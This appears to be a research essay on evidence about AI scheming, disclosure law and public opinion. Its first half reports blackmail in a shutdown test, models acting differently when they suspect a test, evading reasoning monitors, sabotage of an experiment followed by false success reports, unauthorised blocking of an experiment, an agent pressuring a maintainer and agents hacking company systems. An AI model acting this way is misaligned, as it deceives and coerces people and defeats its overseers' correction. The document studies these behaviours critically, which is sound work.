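Some scientists think researchers read too much into tests like this one. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare such tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as proof that she could combine words. They did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. After he published his results, this research lost its funding.

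Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included moves that were merely unexpected, some of which may just have been bad moves.

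A frightening scenario can also make an ordinary result look sinister. If a researcher told a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another was better, nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. Summerfield and colleagues think a model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing much the same thing.

The blackmail study avoids some of these faults because it counted every run and included runs without threats for comparison. It can still be criticised for closing off other ways of reaching the goal and putting strong pressure on the model, as its supplementary material acknowledges. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, which is useful to anyone planning for the worst case, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in other situations.

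The usual reply is that models have since misbehaved outside staged scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, after he rejected its code, to pressure him into reversing the decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and, according to a Reuters explainer on CNA, Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low" because these incidents had made the company less certain.

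The matplotlib case is the closest to the blackmail study, since an agent tried to coerce a real person and no researcher had set up the situation to provoke it. The break-ins are more ambiguous. They happened while developers were testing the models' hacking skills, so they may reveal more about poorly isolated tests than about hidden goals. Summerfield and colleagues, who had never claimed such behaviour was impossible, asked for better evidence of how often it occurs and why. A handful of incidents can't supply that evidence.

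### Whether the model seemed to recognise the test

"Agentic Misalignment", the blackmail study, also included additional runs in which Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

If that gap reflects how the model decides what to do, its score depends heavily on how often it suspects a test:

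measured rate = *s* × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − *s*) × rate when it does not,

where *s* is the share of runs in which it suspects one. With the study's two rates, a model that suspected a test in 10% of runs would have a measured blackmail rate of about 50%. If a later version suspected a test in 90% of runs and was otherwise identical, its measured rate would be about 11%. A developer could report a large improvement even though the model would behave just as badly whenever it took a situation to be real.

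Other experiments have not found such a clear pattern. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to change a model's belief directly by telling a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, that the mailbox in the blackmail scenario was a live corporate account. This did not clearly change how often the model attempted blackmail, which was in 13 of 120 runs without the information and 8 to 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt the information appeared. But the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was little suspicion to remove.

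In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These are very small samples, but they are a reason not to assume that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the term "evaluation awareness". Models can identify transcripts of tests more often than chance, but an image classifier can also tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection to the word "awareness" is fair, but it doesn't make the scores easier to interpret.

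Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Researchers often rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model suspects a test, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. A useful disclosure would therefore give the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, report the rate of bad behaviour separately for those runs, and state that the model may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

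### Why newer models score better

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the 2025 test. But a model that never blackmails anyone in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3% on that test. A greater concern is that the test has been public since 2025, so developers can train their models to pass it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is unusually informative about the cause of the blackmail. Anthropic now thinks the behavior came mainly from pre-training and that post-training failed to discourage it. Nearly all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare a model well for controlling an email account.

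Anthropic then tried several remedies on experimental models. It first trained a model on situations very similar to the tests, using only examples in which the model had behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. It achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Those examples were quite unlike the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

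Models with the same near-zero score on a test can behave differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test after Anthropic trained it on similar artificial situations. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Readers who knew only the blackmail rates would have had no reason to expect this difference. To avoid assuming that the models behave alike, readers need to know what kinds of behaviour the developer rewarded and whether the training examples resembled the published tests, but they don't need the full training recipe.

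New tests are harder to prepare for. Lynch and colleagues (2026) wrote new simulations and ran them on models from six developers. One is set in a fictional AI laboratory that is about to remove parts of a model linked to introspection. The AI agent running the experiment has already objected and been overruled. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure would appear to work but have no effect. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him, but refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting.

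Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the laboratory experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The 95% range for the rate of hidden interference is about 34% to 74%, so 20 runs give only a rough estimate. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so once. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they were looking for failures and had fitted some details to particular models. A low rate may mean only that they did not find the situation in which that model fails. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified the runs, and the 95% range does not account for its mistakes. Lynch and colleagues published all the transcripts, so other people can check its classifications.

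### Comparing behaviour with a written standard

To judge a model's values, readers need to compare its behaviour with what its developer intended. Claude's constitution asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". It also tells Claude not to deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their tasks. These instructions are specific enough for researchers to test whether a model follows them, and for readers to see when it doesn't.

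Google has not published a comparable document for Gemini, so Lynch and colleagues used Anthropic's constitution to assess a Google model. The substitution hardly matters for secret sabotage, which no developer would want, but it matters more for behaviour on which reasonable people disagree. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team what it had done. Some people would admire this as honest dissent, while others would call it insubordination. A specification lets readers see which view the developer takes. Readers also need to know who wrote it, whom they consulted and who can change it.

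A system card should then report how the model performed, including unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, does this in places. It reports that when the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A business planning to run the model with its own safeguards could act on that result.

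The overall verdict is harder to use. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to a separate risk report for the reasoning. Readers cannot tell from the rating alone how much worse the results would have to be for Anthropic to change it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the system card for Claude's later 5.2 models, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's threshold for biological risks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested and partly because very similar models judge the results.

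Outside testers can help with this. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and a rival has the skill and motive to find faults. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and controls what it concludes from them. Its low figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models therefore deserve more trust than the same figures from the companies themselves.

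### What the law requires

Developers publish much of this information voluntarily, but some laws now require parts of it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a system card can serve as this report.

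SB 53 treats some deception by AI as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The other kinds of critical incident all involve death, injury or other actual harm, but deception can qualify before it hurts anyone. To qualify, a model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in the words of a California State Assembly analysis. The blackmail study would therefore not count, and neither would a released chatbot that routinely lied to users about finishing their work.

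These incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized annual summary of them. The state also receives developers' summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Developers may delete trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

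The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about training. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. The summary covers public datasets, licensed material, user data, AI-generated data and web pages, and lists the websites that supplied the most text. The template does not cover what the developer rewarded the model for. If officials request it, developers must give them a fuller technical account, including what they designed the model to optimise.

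A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each one, including the principles they intend the model to follow. They need to publish a summary only if this would help assess or reduce serious risks.

| Law | What anyone can read | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
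| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Incident reports and the risks of models in internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar frameworks and reports | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of training data and sometimes of safety reports | Technical documents on request, full safety reports and serious incidents |

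None of these laws makes developers publish a model specification or say how often their models deceive people. US federal law requires even less. According to the explainer on CNA, no broad federal rule makes developers disclose dangerous or deceptive behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A developer that finds such behaviour in its own tests may therefore not have to tell anyone. Publicly traded companies do have to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is important to investors, and state laws require companies to notify people whose private data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its products.

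The gap matters most for unreleased models. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers could not control the companies' most advanced models. The claim is hard to check because outsiders can't test models that haven't been released. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that holding a model back while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

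### A list of contents

A public disclosure that let people judge a model's training, values and honesty would contain at least the following.

1. **An outline of the training.** It should cover the main sources of data, the kinds of behaviour the developer rewarded, and any training on situations like those in the tests. Without this, readers can't tell whether a good score reflects better values or practice on the test. An auditor with confidential access to the training records should check it.

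2. **The model specification and who chose it.** Readers need a standard to compare the model with, and the names of the people responsible for it. An auditor can confirm that the developer trained the model towards the published text. Whether the values in it are good ones is for the public to debate.

3. **Results for the main promises in the specification, including failures.** A developer that picks its own examples will tend to pick flattering ones. Outside testers should choose some of the tests and be free to publish what they find.

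4. **How often the model deceived people in tests, and in what setting.** The disclosure should give the number of runs, the margin of error, the model's instructions, its other options and the method of judging each run. These details would have corrected most of the misunderstandings about the blackmail study. Independent researchers should repeat the tests, and people should check a sample of any judgements made by AI.

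5. **Signs that the model recognised a test.** Results should appear separately for runs with and without such signs, because a falling rate of deception may only mean that the model has become better at spotting tests. Testers need access to the model's written reasoning to check this, and preferably to its internal workings.

6. **Incidents outside tests, including those involving unreleased models.** Experiments can't show what happens in ordinary use. A regulator should compare the published account with the developer's full records, and anyone harmed should be able to dispute it.

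7. **What the developer has left out or doesn't know.** Otherwise readers may take a missing result for a reassuring one. A reviewer who has seen the complete version should confirm that each deletion protects people, and not just the company's reputation.

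## Does information about AI change what people believe?

Many people who read such a disclosure would start with a mistaken idea of how a chatbot works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a later analysis of the survey data, reports their answers.

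| What people thought the AI was doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Random guessing among the four options would have led 25% of people to choose it, and the survey's margin of error was 3.2 points, so the public did no better than chance. But 45% chose the same wrong answer, which suggests that people were not all guessing. Their mistake is understandable, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, though they still compose the reply a word at a time.

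Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Only 27% of regular users chose the right answer, and 44% chose the database. People did somewhat better when asked how AI systems learn to write. About 39% knew that the systems learn from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

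These beliefs could affect how people interpret a report that a model deceived someone. A person who thinks programmers write the model's rules might conclude that a programmer told it to lie and that the company should delete the instruction. A person who thinks the model looks up answers in a database might blame an outdated entry. Neither would have much reason to ask what the developer rewarded the model for, or how the developer tested the trained model.

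The survey can't show how firmly people hold these beliefs. The four shares add up to 100%, leaving no share for "don't know", so some of the 45% may have had no real opinion and would be easier to inform than the rest.

Americans say they have heard more about AI in recent years. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of the 5,119 adults in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, although Pew changed the wording slightly in 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half of adults did not use chatbots. Pew didn't ask what people knew about AI, so its figures can't show whether four years of news taught them anything about how it works.

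People can trust a system without understanding it. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 71% trusted language models at least somewhat to give accurate information on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services. Respondents trusted language models less than experts and search engines, but more than newspapers and television.

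These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% of Britons in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users' odds of trusting the models were 3.3 to 4.5 times other people's. If only 35% of the sample had used a model every week, as in the Ipsos survey, a rough calculation from those odds lowers trust on health from 67% to about 57%, which is still a majority. Trusting a language model "somewhat" may be reasonable, since its answers are often right, but many of these people have probably never considered that a model might mislead them for reasons other than gaps in its knowledge.

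### Reading about the risks of AI

Several survey experiments have tested whether news about AI changes people's views, though they have mostly used general stories about AI's dangers and benefits.

Critics like Bender and Hanna fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the texts in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

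The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the shift was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

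They needed that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Even if none of the 69 hypotheses were true, about 3.5 of them (69 × 0.05) would pass that test.

The experiments give little support to the critics' fear that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, at least when people read a few headlines once. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. All the groups in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. A year of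 extinction stories in a newspaper might still crowd out other coverage, which experiments of this kind cannot test.

Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs right after people read the headlines. In some experiments they also asked about AI policy and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their main article focuses on perceived risks and does not report these results.

Another experiment, from May 2024, did compare beliefs with policy views. Researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, jobs, safety and education, and gave others a similar-length article on its risks in the same areas. About 850 people in each of these two groups completed the survey. A control group of 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. Everyone answered on seven-point scales.

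The article on risks worsened people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, or 13% of the range, but raised the importance they gave government regulation by only 0.21 points, or 3.5%. The article on benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no clear effect on views on regulation. Beliefs moved much further than policy views did, roughly as the sceptics predicted.

The article on risks also slightly reduced people's faith that science can solve problems. That could hurt campaigners who want governments to listen to scientists about AI.

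The size of these effects is uncertain because of how the researchers handled inattentive people. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. If the three groups started out equal in size, the researchers lost more than a third of the people assigned an article. Those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

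The length of the message may matter as well. In an earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, each message was a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a warning, 59% among those who read something hopeful and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. A headline that someone scrolls past may be closer to one of those sentences than to a 400-word article.

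Positive information can also reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. The article on benefits in the 2024 experiment did not weaken support for regulation, so the effect may depend on the subject or the wording. A developer that has to publish its models' failures can publish their successes at the same time, but most of these experiments gave people only one side, so they provide little evidence about readers who hear both.

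### Newcomers and people who already know the arguments

A longer discussion might change people's beliefs more than an article does. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

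The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven bands, so it could only move by whole bands. Of those 89 people, 61% stayed in the same band, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

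People who knew the subject least moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

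This pattern fits the simple model of learning described earlier, in which new evidence counts for less when someone already has a lot. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at understanding human values. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation.

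The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. It had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for an hour, or to be polite to a speaker in the same room. The polls were anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure to be polite but not removed it. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and anyone surprised by the talk may have remembered knowing less than they did. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he gave the talk, wrote the book and co-wrote the study.

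The audience was also unusually worried about AI to begin with. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their average estimate of the risk was about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who had come to hear about a book with that title may have been easier to persuade than a random sample, or harder, because many had already accepted the argument.

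The Harvard result seems to conflict with Gilens's finding that specific facts had the most effect on people who already knew the most about politics. Similarly, in an experiment by Heinrich and Witko, information about AI replacing jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology (cited in Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*).

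These findings can be reconciled, because Kestin and Soares asked about the size of a risk, while the other researchers asked about policy. Someone new to AI can easily revise a risk estimate after hearing an argument for the first time, but judging which law would help may take more background knowledge. If so, disclosures would change beliefs about risk among people who know little about AI, and policy views among people who know a lot. No study has tested both effects on the same people.

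### What people say would move them to act

Campaigners want to know which information would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person picked the most and least compelling message from 15 sets of four, so they saw each message about three times.

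Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, then messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect an AI takeover with their own lives, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce the larger dangers.

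The method ranks messages against one another but does not measure whether any of them works. One of the 18 would come first even if none would persuade people to sign a petition. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed beliefs, though people might have called them unconvincing if asked.

A theme's score can depend heavily on one badly worded message. Mental health scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages had average scores.

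The authors' employers have a stake in the results. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and their co-authors work for an agency that runs campaigns and for a policy think tank. They openly want to mobilise the public, and they share the fear that AI could cause human extinction. But their result is awkward for people who campaign on that fear, so it is not simply what they would have wanted to find.

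Their focus groups also raise a problem for their advice. People cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the most compelling of the 18 messages could therefore lead people to take a course instead of writing to their representative.

Concrete events may draw more public attention than general warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after well-known expert warnings, including the 2023 statement on extinction signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. Searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide followed conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, and other news may have contributed to the rise. Still, the contrast suggests an incident report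 with an identifiable victim could attract attention that a system card would not.

By contrast, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people could design AI to serve the public. A campaign could follow both this advice and the advice to talk about jobs and children by starting with a harm and then presenting a remedy. None of the six themes in the American test concerned how developers train AI or whether it deceives people, so the ranking can't show how disclosures about either would compare.

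### Perceived risk and support for regulation

People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want strict rules. Bullock and colleagues measured this link in a survey of 1,099 American adults from 2023. They combined four questions about risk into one score, including whether AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm future generations. They then fitted an equation of this form:

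support for slowing AI = *a* + *b* × perceived risk + *c* × trust in government + *d* × trust in AI companies + other terms.

The other terms covered trust in AI itself and characteristics such as age, sex and income. Bullock and colleagues expressed everything in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, and found that *b* was 0.49. So if two people were alike on the other terms, but one scored a standard deviation higher on perceived risk, that person's support for slowing AI would be about half a standard deviation higher. For banning some kinds of advanced AI, *b* was 0.59.

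Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show whether information about risks raises support for regulation. People's opposition to AI may come before their beliefs about its risks, as Hopkins and colleagues suspected of opposition to immigration. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their work might say both that it is dangerous and that it should be banned. A general distrust of new technology could also produce both answers. Bullock and colleagues allowed for several kinds of trust, but no survey can measure every such influence. And since people mostly answered by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, someone who tends to agree with any statement would score high on both perceived risk and support for regulation.

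The 2024 experiment with mock articles offers a rough check. The article on risks worsened people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points, which is about half of the standard deviation of 1.62 in Bullock and colleagues' risk score. If greater concern raised support for regulation as strongly as the survey's correlation suggests, support should have risen by

(0.80 ÷ 1.62) × 0.49 × 1.56 = 0.38 points,

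where 1.56 is the standard deviation of support for slowing AI. It actually rose by 0.21 points. The two studies asked different questions a year apart, so this comparison can't be exact. But it is a reason to suspect that the correlation overstates what information can do, perhaps by a factor of two.

In the survey, support for slowing AI development was lower among people who trusted AI companies and higher among people who trusted the government. Disclosing bad behaviour could therefore increase support for rules both by making AI seem more dangerous and by making its developers seem less trustworthy. But a company that reports its own failures may seem honest, and people's greater trust in it could offset some of that effect. An experiment could easily test whether such reports raise or lower trust.

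### The experiment that is missing

As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have told a random sample of the public how developers train language models, or that the models deceived people in tests, and then measured the effect on policy views. Studies of "made with AI" labels don't fill this gap, because they test how people react to learning that AI made a picture or article, not to learning how models are trained or how their values go wrong. The experiments on AI risk described above also don't report what people thought weeks later.

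The missing experiment would be simple. One group could read how developers train a model and why its values can differ from the intended ones. A second could read a plain account of a test in which models deceived people, like the statement about blackmail in the previous section. A third could read the same account with a developer's reply, since most people would see the two together in the news. A fourth could read an equally long text on another subject. Researchers would give everyone the same attention check, ask them about facts, trust and specific laws, and repeat the questions a month later.

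The main obstacle is size. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 3.92 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the effect as a proportion. This gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% standard. An effect of 5 percentage points, Coppock's estimate for a typical message, needs about 1,570 people in each group. If the effect faded to 2 points, which is within the range he found after ten days, the researchers would need 9,800 in each group, and more at the start because some would drop out. Asking people for their views before they read anything would reduce these numbers, sometimes by a lot. Otherwise, a study with 1,000 people in each group could easily miss a small lasting change and report that the information had no effect.

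## What citizens conclude when they have time, evidence and experts to question

Most experiments on AI risk gave people a few minutes to read something alone, without the discussion that Dewey considered essential, so they may have measured little more than reactions to headlines. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people hours or days to learn about a subject, discuss it and question experts. They are also a more direct way to find out what informed people want than estimating "enlightened preferences", because the participants have studied the subject.

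### How the two methods work

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran one in November 2025 with Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models. The poll was about AI wearables, mainly glasses that process and record the wearer's surroundings.

The 319 American participants took a survey and received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They met online in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people to talk and intervened if anyone was rude. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered in front of all the participants. The groups did not have to reach agreement, and at the end the participants took the survey again. Because opinion might have changed between the two dates without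 the event, a control group took both surveys but did not attend.

In a citizens' assembly, a small group usually meets over several days, and its members write recommendations together. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held over two weekends in November 2025. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland heard from experts and two members of parliament, then chose five issues to work on. On the last day they drafted proposals and voted on which to keep. Assembly members can ask for things the organisers never thought of, which people filling in a survey usually can't. But 40 people are too few to measure public opinion, since even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

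### More favourable to AI, and more in favour of rules

People in the Stanford forum came to like AI more but also became more opposed to having no rules for it. The share who thought AI had positive effects on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The table shows some of their views on AI glasses.

| View | Before | After | Change among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to having no rules for use in public | 47.9% | 64.5% | +12.5 points |
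| Opposed to glasses that decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% | +12.6 points |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% | +14.6 points |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +4.8 points |
| People should decide for themselves how to use them in public | 59.2% | 67.9% | +2.8 points |

The last column is a correction for people who had no opinion at first:

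share among people with an opinion = share of everyone ÷ (1 − share who don't know).

On the last question, for example, the "don't know" share fell from 10.7% to 1.7%, while support among people with an opinion rose only from 66.3% to 69.1%. Most of the apparent change in support therefore came from undecided people making up their minds.

After this correction, the first three changes are still 12 to 15 points, well over twice Coppock's estimate for a typical political message. But support for government control of glasses in public did not clearly rise, since the change in its average rating could easily have been due to chance. Participants distrusted the government's motives and competence, and doubted that it could enforce such rules. Informed people who want rules may therefore still not want a new law.

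The Stanford researchers have asked about AI's positive effects in ten national samples since 2023. In every sample, the share who saw positive effects rose after deliberation, by 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States, however, 47.2% saw them after deliberating in 2025, compared with 49.8% before deliberating in 2023. The forums covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but two years of living with AI may have changed opinion more than the forum did.

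The report on the 2025 forum compares the control group with the participants only before the event, so it can't show how much opinion would have changed without deliberation. A separate experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, used a control group and provides better evidence. It found that people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of those uses overall.

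Participants in other recent events were also both accepting of AI and cautious about it. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though less so if a person had to approve the final action. Members of the Swiss assembly ended with a more favourable view of AI, according to an exit survey of 39 of them, but they still asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

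### What people learned

Participants in the Stanford forum learned much more about AI vocabulary than about how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI", the industry's term for the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a hallucination is rose from 38% to 55%. The share who could say how models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12% to 13%.

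Opinions on rules changed considerably even though more than half of the participants still didn't know how models learn. The published figures are averages for the whole group, so they can't show whether the people who learned most also changed their minds most. But the discussions suggest that opinions changed for another reason. Participants talked about students cheating, strangers who had not agreed to be recorded, and blind people who might need glasses that work without constant permission. They could judge these consequences without understanding the technology, much as Dewey expected.

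This suggests that supporters of disclosure may change people's views less by explaining pre-training than by describing what a model did to someone.

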